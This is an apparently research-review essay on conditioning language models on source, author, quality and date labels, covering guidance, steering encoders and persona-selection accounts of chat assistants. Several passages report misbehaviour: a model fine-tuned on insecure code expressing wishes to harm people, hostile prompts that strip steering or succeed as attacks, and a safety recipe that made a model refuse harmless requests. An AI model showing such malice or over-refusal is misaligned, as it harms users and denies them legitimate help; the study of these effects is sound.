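$$L = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(x \mid c, s)\right] + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(x \mid c)\right]$$

A perfect predictor minimizes both terms at once, whatever the mixture of labelled and unlabelled text, because its input shows whether a label is present. Labels therefore don't make an ideal model worse at predicting unlabelled text, provided some of the training text is unlabelled. If they make a real network worse, the reason is that it has finite capacity and learns to infer the source only from the unlabelled share of the text.

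### An experiment with 32 grammars

Higuchi and colleagues looked for this drawback in artificial text, where they knew the source of every string. To make a string, their program starts with one symbol and replaces it with two or three others, then replaces each of those in turn, for five levels. Each level has two possible sets of replacement rules, and a coin toss picks one set for the whole string. The five tosses give 32 possible grammars, which serve as the sources.

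The label recorded the results of the first one, three or five tosses. Half the training strings had a label, and the other half had blank tokens in its place so that every input was the same length. The researchers trained 12-layer transformers with each kind of label, and others with no labels. They computed the loss only on the strings.

All the models had the same average loss when tested without labels. At the five positions reported, from the first token to the fifty-first, their losses differed by at most 0.0005. Models trained with labels did much better when the test strings had labels too.

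Next, they gave each model the opening of a string, again without labels, let it write the rest, and checked whether the result was grammatical. The table shows the share of strings that passed.

| Levels labelled in training | 1-token prompt | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
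| Three | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With five-token prompts, the models with three or five labelled levels did far worse than the unlabelled model. With prompts of ten tokens or more, the models with one or three labelled levels matched the unlabelled model or did slightly better. The fully labelled model did worse than the unlabelled one at ten tokens and about equally well with longer prompts.

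The networks' internal states showed a similar pattern. Higuchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify from these states which rules had produced a string. After five tokens, the classifiers did about as well as chance on models trained with three or five labelled levels, and notably better on the model trained without labels. By 50 or 100 tokens, the difference had largely disappeared.

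Higuchi and colleagues conclude that labels make $p(x \mid c, s)$ easier to learn and $p(s \mid c)$ harder, and that these effects cancel in the average loss. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if they cancelled at every listed position and for all three amounts of labelling.

The collapse at five tokens is also hard to reconcile with the unchanged loss. All real strings are grammatical, so a model whose samples were grammatical less than 1% of the time would give all the real continuations together less than 1% of its probability. That would add at least 6.6 bits per string to its loss. Strings have at most 243 tokens, so the increase would be at least 0.027 bits per token, which should be easy to see next to differences of 0.0005.

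The way the models generated text may explain the mismatch. On one-token prompts, the models with one labelled level averaged 0.20, with a spread of 0.40. Five runs would give exactly these figures if one always succeeded and the other four always failed. Greedy decoding produces such all-or-nothing results because it always continues the same opening in the same way. A tiny change in probabilities can also make it produce a different string. If Higuchi and colleagues used greedy decoding, the fall from 0.81 to zero is probably larger than ordinary sampling would show.

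The classifier results are the stronger evidence that labels weaken early inference, because they don't depend on decoding. But a linear classifier can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

The grammar check accepts any string that some combination of the rules could produce, even one that mixes both sets of rules at the same level. A model could therefore pass while switching between sources halfway through a string, and the experiment doesn't show how often that happened.

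### Does the result carry over to web text?

Five words of English can reveal a lot about their source, which may not be true of five tokens from an artificial grammar. "My landlord is suing me" already suggests a legal advice forum. But the web has far more than 32 sources, and experiments on web text have usually left only a tenth of it unlabelled, compared with half in the grammar experiment.

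The best test on web text is in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, where Fan and colleagues trained seven models with different labels or combinations of labels. Without worked examples in the prompt, six of the seven scored 0.4 to 0.9 points below the ordinary model. With five worked examples in each prompt, only three scored below it. The examples improved six of the seven labelled models but left the ordinary model's average unchanged.

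This is the pattern expected from the grammar experiment, but on a much smaller scale. Six models out of seven is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because every comparison uses the same ordinary model.

Gao and colleagues ran their main comparisons with five examples in the prompt, which favours labels. The one-point gain they report for MeCo may therefore not apply to a question asked without examples.

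In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues' classifiers were more accurate on models trained with labels than on an ordinary model. The classifiers used the network's state after as many as 100 tokens, by which point the gap between the models in the grammar experiment had also closed. This result is compatible with the grammar experiment if training with labels delays a model's first inference about the source but improves later ones.

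### Adding unlabelled text

Gao and colleagues compared four ways of training the same 1.6-billion-parameter model, and tested all four without labels.

| Training text | Average over ten tests |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.7 |
| Labels throughout | 50.3 |
| 90% labelled and 10% unlabelled, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Labelled for the first 90%, unlabelled for the last 10% (MeCo) | 56.7 |

Training with labels throughout lowered the average score by more than five points, and two tests account for about three quarters of the drop. Scores fell from 64.8 to 37.2 on a common-sense test and from 42.7 to 28.8 on a set of hard science questions. The score on a truthfulness test rose from 35.2 to 41.0.

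Every prompt contained five worked examples, so short prompts can't explain this loss. A simpler explanation is that the model had never seen an unlabelled document and handled the unfamiliar format badly. Leaving a tenth of the documents unlabelled may help mainly by making that format familiar, and only partly by giving the model practice at inferring sources, but the scores don't distinguish these two effects.

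The average was about the same whether the final unlabelled stage, or cooldown, took up 10% of training (56.7) or 20% (56.8), but it was lower at 30% (56.2). It is unclear whether a cooldown is better than mixing. The 0.3-point difference comes from one run of each, and repeat runs of the ordinary model differed by as much as 0.2 points.

Fan and colleagues point out in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that mixing lets developers immediately use any intermediate version of the model without labels. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had to give every intermediate version its own cooldown of 16 billion tokens to measure MeCo's progress during training.

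### Labels in training, at use, or both

A developer might also want a model that works with labels when users supply them. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested models trained with and without labels on inputs with and without labels. They trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters from scratch, each on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. The label gives an article's web address, country and continent.

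For one pair of billion-parameter models, they report perplexity on 1,000 new articles in all four combinations, counting only the articles' own words.

| Training | Label at use | No label at use |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Without labels | 9.85 | 9.97 |

Compared with using no labels, labels lower the loss by about 0.10 bits per token when they are present in both training and use, but raise it by about 0.07 bits when they are present only in training. Higuchi and colleagues found no such increase, but half of their training strings were unlabelled. The difference between 10.45 and 9.97 is uncertain because their 95% ranges overlap. Comparing the results article by article would be more precise, since both models were tested on the same articles.

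The result was different for models trained on news from a single continent. Mukherjee and colleagues report that, of these, models given labels only in training did better than models given none, but worse than models given labels in both training and testing. Perhaps removing the labels did less harm because the continent was the same in every label, so the model never had to infer it.

*MAPLE* was mainly meant to improve answers to regional questions. "Which agency releases census numbers?" has a different answer in each country, and a model may have learned several of them without learning which to give. The researchers generated candidate questions with GPT-5.4 and filtered them down to 1,700 that don't name a country. Each question comes with two countries where the answers differ. To pass, a model had to prefer the right answer for each country when the prompt's label named that country.

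When all models had the label in the prompt, training with labels raised the pass rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with 3 billion. Without a label, the prompts for the two countries are identical, so every model scores zero by construction. The test therefore can't show how much training with labels hurts a model that has to work without them.

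A small model can learn to use a country label without *MAPLE*'s labelled training format. Qwen2.5-3B, a released model from another developer, passed 25.3% of the pairs when it received the country only in the prompt.

*MAPLE* reports larger gains in ordinary accuracy on the same questions, of 6.7 points for the smaller model and 9.2 for the larger. These figures compare a model that had labels at both stages with one that had none, so part of the gain comes from telling the model which country the question is about. On 17,000 questions that already named the country, the gains were only 0.9 and 2.1 points.

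The web address alone provided most of the reduction in perplexity, probably because about 43% of the addresses contain a country code. When the researchers left a continent out of training, the model predicted news from that continent less well, and adding labels didn't make up for the missing text.

Mukherjee and colleagues also came close to measuring the trade-off between using a label and inferring it. After a model trained without labels had processed a headline, a linear classifier could identify the continent from the model's internal state 67.5% of the time, up from 49.5% early in training and compared with 25% for guessing. The figure was 91.5% for a model trained with web addresses, but that model had just processed the address. A fairer test would give both models only the headline.

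### What this means for a designer

How much training with labels hurts a model that must work without them depends on the length of its prompt. Prompts are short when a program completes the first line of an email, writes a headline, answers a one-line question or generates documents from an empty context. They are long when it continues a report, edits existing code or follows several worked examples. A model trained with labels and some unlabelled text should lose little on long prompts.

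For short prompts, the simplest solution is to include the label, so that the model doesn't have to infer it. Where that isn't possible, Higuchi and colleagues advise against labels that contain much more than a typical prompt reveals. In their experiment, labelling a single level barely reduced performance on five-token prompts. The labels in *Step 3.5 Flash* include the language, type of content and source. A few words usually make the first two obvious, but the source is much harder to guess. But detailed labels such as full web addresses speed up training most, so a developer who avoids them may lose most of the benefit.

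Dropping labels at random throughout training suits a model that will sometimes receive a label and sometimes not. A cooldown suits one that will nearly always work without. In both cases, the unlabelled texts determine what the model assumes when it sees no label:

$$p(x \mid c, \text{no label}) = \sum_s p(x \mid c, s)\; p(s \mid c, \text{no label})$$

Unlabelled texts should have the same mix of sources as labelled ones, unless the developer wants the model to write differently when the label is missing. If a developer drops labels only from forum posts, a missing label becomes evidence of a forum post. If the cooldown contains only textbooks, the model will lean towards writing like a textbook whenever the label is missing. Some developers may want that effect, and many already save their most carefully selected text for the end of pretraining. Gao and colleagues took their cooldown text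 from the same corpus as the labelled text.

When a label has several fields, dropping each one independently rarely removes the whole label. Suppose a label has four fields and the developer drops each from 10% of texts. The model will learn to handle incomplete labels, but all four fields will be missing from only one text in 10,000. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that leaves about 10 million tokens without any label, compared with 10 billion if the developer drops the whole label from 10% of texts. If the model must handle both incomplete and missing labels, the developer needs to drop individual fields from some texts and the whole label from others.

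No experiment has established the best share of training text to leave unlabelled. A tenth worked well on web text with long prompts, while the grammar models did badly on short prompts even though half of their training strings were unlabelled. Putting the label after the text, as Fan and colleagues tried in *Beyond URLs*, trains a model to infer the source, but only after it has read the whole passage, so it may not get better at guessing the source from the first few words. Average loss can hide poor performance on short prompts, so developers should test unlabelled prompts of the length they expect, with the decoding method they plan to use.

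## Setting the author or source at generation time

When a model has been trained on text labelled by author or source, users can choose the label at generation time. They can keep one label throughout a text, change it partway, blend two labels or exaggerate one. How well each works depends on the model's training data.

### Fixing, changing and mixing labels

Training prepares a model for a label that stays the same throughout. With the label set to author A, an ideal model from the spelling example writes "colour" 95% of the time, whatever the context contains.

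The effect of changing the label partway through a text is harder to predict. Every training sequence in CTRL had a single source code, so no training example showed a code changing mid-text. If a user replaces A's label with B's after the second paragraph, the model might switch to B's habits at once. It might also continue as A, because in training B's label appeared only on texts B had written from the start. Both behaviours are consistent with the same training loss. Developers can avoid the ambiguity by labelling each sentence or passage separately, so that the label changes within some training documents.

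A user can blend two authors by picking A or B at random for each document, so that half the documents spell like A and half like B. Averaging the two author vectors instead creates a third author. If the log-odds of "colour" change in proportion to the vector, this author has a 50% chance of writing "colour" at each occurrence. The unlabelled model does not imitate this "average author". The two methods also give different results for unequal blends. Picking A three times out of four gives "colour" 72.5% of the time, while a vector three quarters of the way from B to A gives 81%.

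Demski has suggested blending several authors' vectors and searching the space of vectors for meaningful directions, such as one for how much an author knows. But training only adjusts the vectors to predict real authors' texts, so it doesn't determine how the network behaves at points between those vectors.

### Guidance from Bayes' rule

A user can also exaggerate a label. After the context $c$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that author $a$ is writing once the next token $x$ is known:

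$$p(a \mid c, x) = \frac{p(x \mid c, a)\; p(a \mid c)}{p(x \mid c)}$$

Dividing both sides by $p(a \mid c)$ gives

$$\frac{p(x \mid c, a)}{p(x \mid c)} = \frac{p(a \mid c, x)}{p(a \mid c)}$$

The left side compares the model's predictions with and without the label. The right side is the factor by which the token raises the probability of $a$. The ratio is therefore large for tokens that reveal the author. At the first spelling, the ratio for "colour" is 0.95/0.23, or 4.1, so that spelling raises A's posterior from 0.20 to 0.83.

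Guidance starts from the unlabelled prediction and multiplies it by this ratio raised to a power $\gamma$, called the strength:

$$p_\gamma(x \mid c, a) \;\propto\; p(x \mid c)\left[\frac{p(x \mid c, a)}{p(x \mid c)}\right]^{\gamma} = \frac{p(x \mid c, a)^{\gamma}}{p(x \mid c)^{\gamma - 1}}$$

At strength 0 the label has no effect, and at strength 1 the formula gives ordinary conditioning. Higher strengths exaggerate the label's effect. At strength 2, the weights for author A's first spelling are $0.95^2/0.23 = 3.92$ for "colour" and $0.05^2/0.77 = 0.003$ for "color", so the probability of "colour" rises from 95% to 99.9%.

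The method came from image generators, where an earlier version used a separate classifier to estimate $p(a \mid c, x)$. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) derives both versions for text. The version above is called classifier-free guidance because the model's own two predictions replace the classifier. The model must work both with and without a label, so developers drop the label from some of the training text. (Strengths in different papers may not be comparable. *Progress by Pieces* (2025), on image generation, counts ordinary conditioning as 0, so its strength of 1 is 2 here.)

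### Why guidance caricatures

A low temperature favours an author's most common choices, while guidance favours those that set the author apart. Suppose a letter writer signs off with "Cheerio" in one letter out of five and "Regards" in the rest, while only 2% of letters in the whole corpus end with "Cheerio". A temperature of 0.5 reduces the chance of "Cheerio" from 20% to 6%. Guidance at strength 2 instead raises it to 75%.

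| Strength | "colour" with author A's label | "Cheerio" with the letter writer's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no label) | 23% | 2% |
| 1 (ordinary conditioning) | 95% | 20% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 3 | 99.999% | 97% |

Rare words can be exaggerated even more. If an author uses a word once in 10,000 words and the corpus contains it once in 10 million, strength 2 raises its frequency to about one word in 11, if the rest of the author's vocabulary is ordinary. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which rules out any token that has a very low probability under ordinary conditioning. This would block the rare word but not "Cheerio", which the letter writer uses in a fifth of letters.

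With an ideal model, the exaggeration fades once the author is clear from the text. After one "colour", the unlabelled prediction is already closer to A's, and the guided probability of using "colour" again is 98.9%. After two, that probability is 95.8%, close to A's real rate. But a trait that first appears late in a text is still fully exaggerated.

Guiding each token also gives slightly different results from applying the formula to whole documents. When the word occurs twice, token-by-token guidance produces "colour" both times in 98.9% of documents, while applying the formula to whole documents does so in 97.9%. *Progress by Pieces* therefore warns that it is generally incorrect to interpret guidance as sampling from a reweighted distribution.

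Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, tested guidance on language models using prompts instead of author labels. They compared the model's predictions with and without the prompt. At a guidance strength of 1.5, most scores on short-answer tests rose. The smallest LLaMA model's score rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on a test of predicting a passage's last word, but fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on trivia questions.

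Stronger guidance made results worse. A small programming model solved 11.0% of problems on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at strength 1.1 and 8.6% at strength 2. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 22.0% without guidance and 17.6% at strength 2. Extra attempts help only if they differ from one another, and guidance makes outputs more alike. In a separate measurement, guidance lowered the average entropy of the next token from 5.4 to 4.7.

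People seem to like moderate exaggeration of a style they have asked for. Sanchez and colleagues collected 611 votes from 71 people on replies by GPT4All, a small chat model, to instructions such as "write a sad response". At guidance strength 3, voters judged that the guided reply followed the instruction better in 75% of comparisons, and it stayed as relevant to the question as the ordinary reply. Relevance fell at strengths of 4 and above. At strength 5, an instruction to be enthusiastic produced a reply about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal that began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

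Guidance nearly doubles the computation because the model makes two predictions for every token. Sanchez and colleagues argue that the output is often as good as that of a model twice the size. Even so, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that guidance is not widely adopted for large language models. It is also unclear from these experiments how well guidance would work with named authors. Judging by the arithmetic, a strength only slightly above 1 would probably be the safest choice for imitating an author without exaggerating their style.

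### Setting a web domain

There is better evidence for ordinary conditioning on a source. Gao and colleagues tested it on their 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model, whose last stage of training had no labels. They made up a suitable domain for each of their ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com for elementary science facts and www.socialskillsassessment.com for questions about social situations. They didn't try several names and keep the best, which would have inflated the results.

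With these labels in the prompt, the model's average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. An ordinary model given the same prompts went from 55.7% to 55.8%. The half-point gain is small and comes from a single model, but it suggests that the final training stage, which had no labels, did not erase what the model had learned about them. Invented domains presumably work because real sites with "fact" or "quiz" in their names tend to carry a certain kind of text, and the model can apply what it learned from them to a new name.

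The choice of label mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples. Gao and colleagues compared a trivia site with 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

| Test | No label | boards.4chan.org | www.factmonster.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions | 69.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
| Harder science questions | 43.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 54.7 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
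| Elementary science facts | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 |

Each score comes from 1,000 questions, so differences of about a point could easily be due to chance, but the 6.2-point gain on CommonsenseQA is too large for that. This gain fits the earlier finding that labels help most when the prompt gives little evidence about the kind of text.

Gao and colleagues also generated 4,096 short texts from each model with no prompt and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. Setting the label to en.wikipedia.org lowered the average toxicity of both models' texts, with a larger drop for the model trained with labels. The model trained without labels probably responded because web pages often mention Wikipedia's address. Fan and colleagues showed that topic labels can also steer a model, even though these labels did not speed up its training.

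### Labels for good and bad text

A source label controls quality only indirectly, since Wikipedia contains some bad sentences and 4chan some good ones. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled quality directly by putting a token meaning "good" or "bad" before every training sentence. In separate experiments, an automatic scorer chose the token by penalizing offensive language, personal information or, for program code, breaches of a style guide. The team trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, and generated text by setting the first token to "good".

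With labels, the average toxicity score of the model's output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. Removing the offensive documents from the corpus was the strongest rival method, but in two of the three experiments it reduced the model's general ability more. Labels let the model learn facts and grammar from an offensive sentence while learning when not to write one. Labelling sentences worked substantially better than labelling whole documents, perhaps because most documents with an offensive sentence also have many harmless ones.

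Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the labels later in training. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half only and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. The models with labels throughout were less likely to write bad text in response to hostile prompts, but their scores kept getting worse over ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts, with no sign of levelling off. Their output was somewhat less varied than an ordinary model's.

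Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, extended the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a tag into harmful passages in the training text. During generation, the program looks ahead and prefers continuations after which the tag is unlikely, rather than setting the tag itself. In terms of Bayes' rule, this uses the probability of the tag given the text instead of the text given the tag, so the model acts as a classifier of its own possible continuations.

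The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but the drop can't be attributed to the tag alone. The full recipe also included filtering the corpus, rewriting harmful pages as educational ones and adding examples of refusals. The recipe made the model refuse some harmless requests as well.

### 844 features and a separate encoder

If a model is trained with only the labels "good" and "bad", a developer who later wants to control something else has to retrain it. Castillo and colleagues therefore replaced sources and grades with 844 described features of the text, which they built from another model's internal state. They used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on Google's Gemma 3. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

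They first discarded features that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret, using GPT-5.6 Luna to assess quality. This left 16,261 features. They then grouped features with similar descriptions and kept the 844 groups that best covered the corpus. To label a passage, they ran it through Gemma and recorded which groups were active. They trained their main model, Mancelle-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of educational web text, repeated for several passes.

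The features go into a separate network, the encoder, rather than into the text as words at the top. The encoder passes its results to every layer of the network that predicts the text. No information flows back, so the text can't change those results. An ordinary prompt lacks this protection because instructions share one context with everything else.

Castillo and colleagues also deliberately made the context less reliable. At 15% of the boundaries between passages, they replaced the continuation with one from another document. A passage about cake might then be followed by one about machines, with only the features indicating the change. This splicing trains the model on the conflict between label and context that Demski described, and rewards it for following the label. In a comparison of smaller models, splicing made steering about 12% stronger with no loss of fluency.

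If the user sets no features, the model predicts the next passage's features from the text so far and conditions on that prediction. The user can still replace the predicted features at any passage.

To test this control, Castillo and colleagues asked ordinary questions and tried to make the answers express an unrelated concept. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept and on fluency. Its concept grades exactly matched those of human readers in 60% of cases, slightly more often than the readers matched each other. The last column of the table gives the share of the concept score that remained under hostile prompts meant to remove the concept.

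| Model and method | Concept | Fluency | Steering kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, features computed from examples | 1.31 | 0.97 | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B, features computed from a one-sentence description | 1.14 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary prompt | 1.19 | 1.57 | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, ordinary prompt | 1.21 | 1.45 | 19% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow concept prompts | 1.61 | 1.08 | 85% |

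Mancelle-3B steers about as strongly as the two prompted open models, since the differences in concept score are within the margin of error. It is far more robust but less fluent.

The last row complicates the case for a separate encoder. Castillo and colleagues gave Pythia, an older open model of similar size, extra training on the same steered conversations, with the concept written into the prompt. It then steered more strongly than Mancelle-3B and kept 85% of its score after the attack, which leaves more of the concept in its answers (roughly 1.4 points, against 1.2 for Mancelle-3B). They point out that the comparison favours Pythia because its instructions took the same form in training and testing.

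Other attacks showed a clearer difference between the two models. In one, hostile prompts removed the concept in 21 of 47 cases for this version of Pythia and in 2 of 37 for Mancelle-3B. Post-training on steered examples therefore seems to provide much of the robustness against milder attacks, and the separate encoder matters more against stronger ones. An attacker who can directly alter the network's internal state can still remove most of the steering.

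A controlled comparison at about 400 million parameters also supports the encoder. Two models had the same training data and recipe, but only one had the encoder. The model with the encoder reached a concept score of 1.51, while the one without it reached 0.93 with a small amount of extra training for each concept and 0.76 with prompts. However, the comparison did not include a version trained to follow concept prompts, which was the strongest competitor at the larger size.

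Mancelle-3B is a weak model by other measures. It scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 38.6% for Pythia after similar instruction training and 57.0% for Qwen2.5-3B. On a programming test, the three models scored 14.0%, 15.2% and 68.9%, respectively. Qwen had more than 20 times as much training text, so Pythia is the fairer comparison. Castillo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the repeated data, but these results can't rule out the possibility that the features themselves lowered the scores.

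Labelling also takes a lot of compute, whereas obtaining a web domain takes none. Labelling used 5–10% of the computing budget, and the share was that low only because the model reused the same labelled text several times. With fresh text throughout, labelling would take around half as much compute as pretraining.

Castillo and colleagues steer a model by moving from its predicted features towards target features. Halfway there, the concept score had risen only from 0.27 to 0.37, compared with 1.31 at the end. A point midway between two labels may therefore behave almost exactly like one of them rather than a blend. At full strength, the same features stay on for every passage, which can exaggerate a label into a caricature even without guidance. When steered with features for loans and mortgages and asked why Kobe beef is so expensive, the model wrote of "high liquidity premiums in international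 real estate marketplaces".

The 844 features don't amount to an author label either. A user could compute the features typical of Jane Smith's columns, but these would mostly describe what she writes about. The curation also dropped features that GPT-5.6 Luna classified as low-level, which may have included the spelling and punctuation habits that distinguish writers.

### An author who knows as much as possible

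If the space of author vectors had a direction for knowledge, a user could move along it to select a more knowledgeable author. Demski proposes looking for the author who knows as much as possible. Since no such person wrote any of the training text, the network would need further training to create this author. The other author vectors should keep working, so that the model can still imitate people who are wrong. The knowledgeable author would also learn to answer as any other author on request, which would give it access to everything the network has learned about the other authors.

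A reader of the proposal objected that this would make models invent more, not less. Suppose someone asks an all-knowing oracle how many fingers they are holding up behind their back. The oracle would know, so a model imitating it gives a number. If the model has no information about the answer and treats every number from zero to five as equally likely, it is wrong five times out of six and never expresses doubt. An honest writer who couldn't see the hand would admit not knowing, but the label excludes such writers.

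This is the mistake from the prize-box example, where a model imitates an expert's confident choice without the expert's knowledge. The objection is right about facts the model hasn't learned. It is weaker for facts the model has learned but would seldom state without the label, because many of the likely authors would get them wrong. The label can help with those facts, as factmonster.com did on CommonsenseQA and a prompt about a careful professor did on questions about popular misconceptions. A user usually can't tell which kind of fact a question involves.

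The reader's alternative is for the model to imitate a writer who knows exactly what the model knows. Demski's plan could be adapted to this, since it describes the knowledgeable author as a real one, the AI system itself. The further training would then have to reward "I don't know" whenever the network lacks the answer. Web pages can't show when "I don't know" is the right answer, because that depends on the network rather than the writer.

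One way to detect invented answers is to ask the same question many times. In *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, Demski explains that a model inventing a citation should produce a different one each time, while a model that has learned the answer should repeat it in different words. This already works fairly well, but it fails when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer. Low temperatures and strong guidance would both weaken the check because they make the answers agree whether or not the model has learned the correct one.

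### News from 2030

Demski's request for news articles from 2030 depends on a date label that no training text carries. But labelling text with its true publication date does remove one source of confusion. In unlabelled text, a page with 2030 in its heading is almost certainly fiction, because its author was writing earlier, so an ideal model given that heading should continue with fiction. With the label, a novel published in 1995 would be marked 1995, whenever its plot is set.

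What the date label can't do is supply evidence about 2030. With a date $d$ as the label, the training loss is an average over the dates in the corpus:

$$L = \sum_d p(d)\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(x \mid c, d)\right]$$

For 2030, $p(d)$ is zero, so two models can have the same loss and make very different predictions about that year. Suppose writers hyphenated "e-mail" 60% of the time in 2010 and 40% in 2020. One network might continue the trend and use the hyphen 20% of the time in 2030. Another might treat any unfamiliar date like the most recent one it knows and stay at 40%. The result depends on how the developer represents dates and how the network generalizes, which Demski concedes nobody understands in detail.

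A model's success on dates its training data covers is weak evidence that it will succeed on dates outside that range. CTRL matched presidents to the years in invented web addresses, but its training text covered those years. MeCo's domains were also invented, but they combined familiar words. A fairer test would withhold the latest two years of text from training, ask the model for articles from those years, and compare them with the real ones. Delasalles and colleagues ran a similar test on journalists' headlines, and most of the benefit of their author vectors disappeared when they tested on later years.

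Even a model that passed would state the result of a 2030 election as fact, because reporters usually know what happened before they write. But each article would describe only one of many possible futures. A large sample of articles would be more informative, but the share that mention an earthquake would not be the probability of one, because newspapers favor unusual events.

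## Speaker labels in chat assistants

Chat assistants already have speaker labels, but only a few broad ones. A chat program joins the conversation into one sequence of tokens and puts a marker at the start of each turn to show who is speaking. The system role is for the developer's instructions, the user role for what a person types, and the assistant role for the model's replies. To get a reply, the program adds the marker that opens an assistant turn and lets the model continue the text.

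Even a base model can act as a crude assistant in this format. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a 2021 method that put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question, so that a helpful reply became the most likely continuation. Post-training makes the samples unnecessary by training the model on conversations in which the assistant always shows the character the developer wants, until the assistant's speaker label alone produces that character.

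The user marker doesn't identify a particular writer, because millions of people type in that role. To predict a user's next words, the model still has to sum over possible authors, as it does for unlabelled text. The assistant marker is closer to an author label, but the character it names wrote none of the pretraining text except the logs of older chatbots. The people who wrote the rest, such as the newspaper columnist Jane Smith, have no markers, so a user who wants Smith's style has to ask the assistant to imitate her.

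### Selecting a character or building one

Researchers describe what post-training does in two ways. It may select a character that the model already learned in pretraining, or it may build a new one. Marks and colleagues argue mainly for selection, and credit the general idea to earlier writers, including Andreas. The forum version of their post, *the persona selection model* (2026), describes post-training as an update on evidence, which Bayes' rule would write as

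$$p(h \mid D) \propto p(h) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, h)$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis about what the assistant is like, and $D$ is the set of training conversations, with inputs $x_i$ and replies $y_i$. Each polite reply lowers the weight of the hypothesis that the assistant is rude.

This view explains why narrow training can have broad effects. In one experiment, a model trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. When users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, the broad effect disappeared, presumably because following a request is not evidence of malice. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, wrote that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

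A commenter on the forum objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Since most people who write insecure code are unskilled, the commenter argued, a model that learned to write it might have inferred an incompetent author instead of a malicious one. The reply was that every training example contained a flaw, often for no apparent reason. Under Bayes' rule, such consistency can greatly raise the probability of malice. If 1 programmer in 100 is malicious and always adds a flaw, 20 are careless and add one to half their programs, and the rest never do, the probability of malice is 9% after one flawed program and 62% after five in a row.

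The commenter accepted that the bird names were harder to explain away, but still reasonably wanted the theory to make surprising predictions in advance. The models trained on insecure code also gave malicious answers only some of the time, which doesn't fit a simple choice between malicious and careless programmers.

Evidence from models' internal states also supports selection. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal states of three chat models as they answered questions as themselves and as 275 characters, such as consultants and ghosts. They subtracted the average state for the characters from the average for the default assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. When they shifted the internal states of two base models in this direction, the models completed "My job is to" more often as therapists or consultants and less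 often as people with a religious purpose. The assistant therefore seems to reuse what the model had learned about helpful people before post-training.

Yet Lu and colleagues also call the assistant an amalgam of many archetypes, which is closer to building a character than to picking one author. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist made a related argument in 2025 that developers never fully defined the assistant, so the model fills in the character with inconsistent patterns from pretraining and post-training.

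G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point out that post-training usually adjusts the model only on the assistant's turns, so the assistant stops being one character among many. They propose that the model moves from simulating a character to acting as one. In support, they measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is lower when the predictions are more certain. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy was about 0.03 bits on its own replies and 2.5 bits on web pages. Some of that gap reflects the kind of text, but entropy was also lower on the model's own replies than on other models' replies to the same questions. The base version showed no such difference.

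Such certainty is hard to get from selection alone. In the spelling example, author A writes "colour" 95% of the time. Post-training on examples that all use "colour" could lead the model to treat the assistant as A, but selection can't raise the probability of "colour" above 95%. If the probability is higher, post-training has also changed the habits the model attributes to A. The assistant's replies are probably more predictable than any person's writing in the corpus, so post-training has apparently altered whatever it selected.

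Marks and colleagues accept much of this. They say that post-training refines the character, and consider the strict view, in which post-training only updates on evidence, somewhat too strong. Lindsey co-wrote all three works, so the two readings hardly come from opposing groups.

### The assistant as a point of comparison

If post-training changes one character more than the rest, the difference should be visible when the model plays other characters. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested this on the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then read the summaries as each of these characters and as the default assistant, and was asked whether it had written them.

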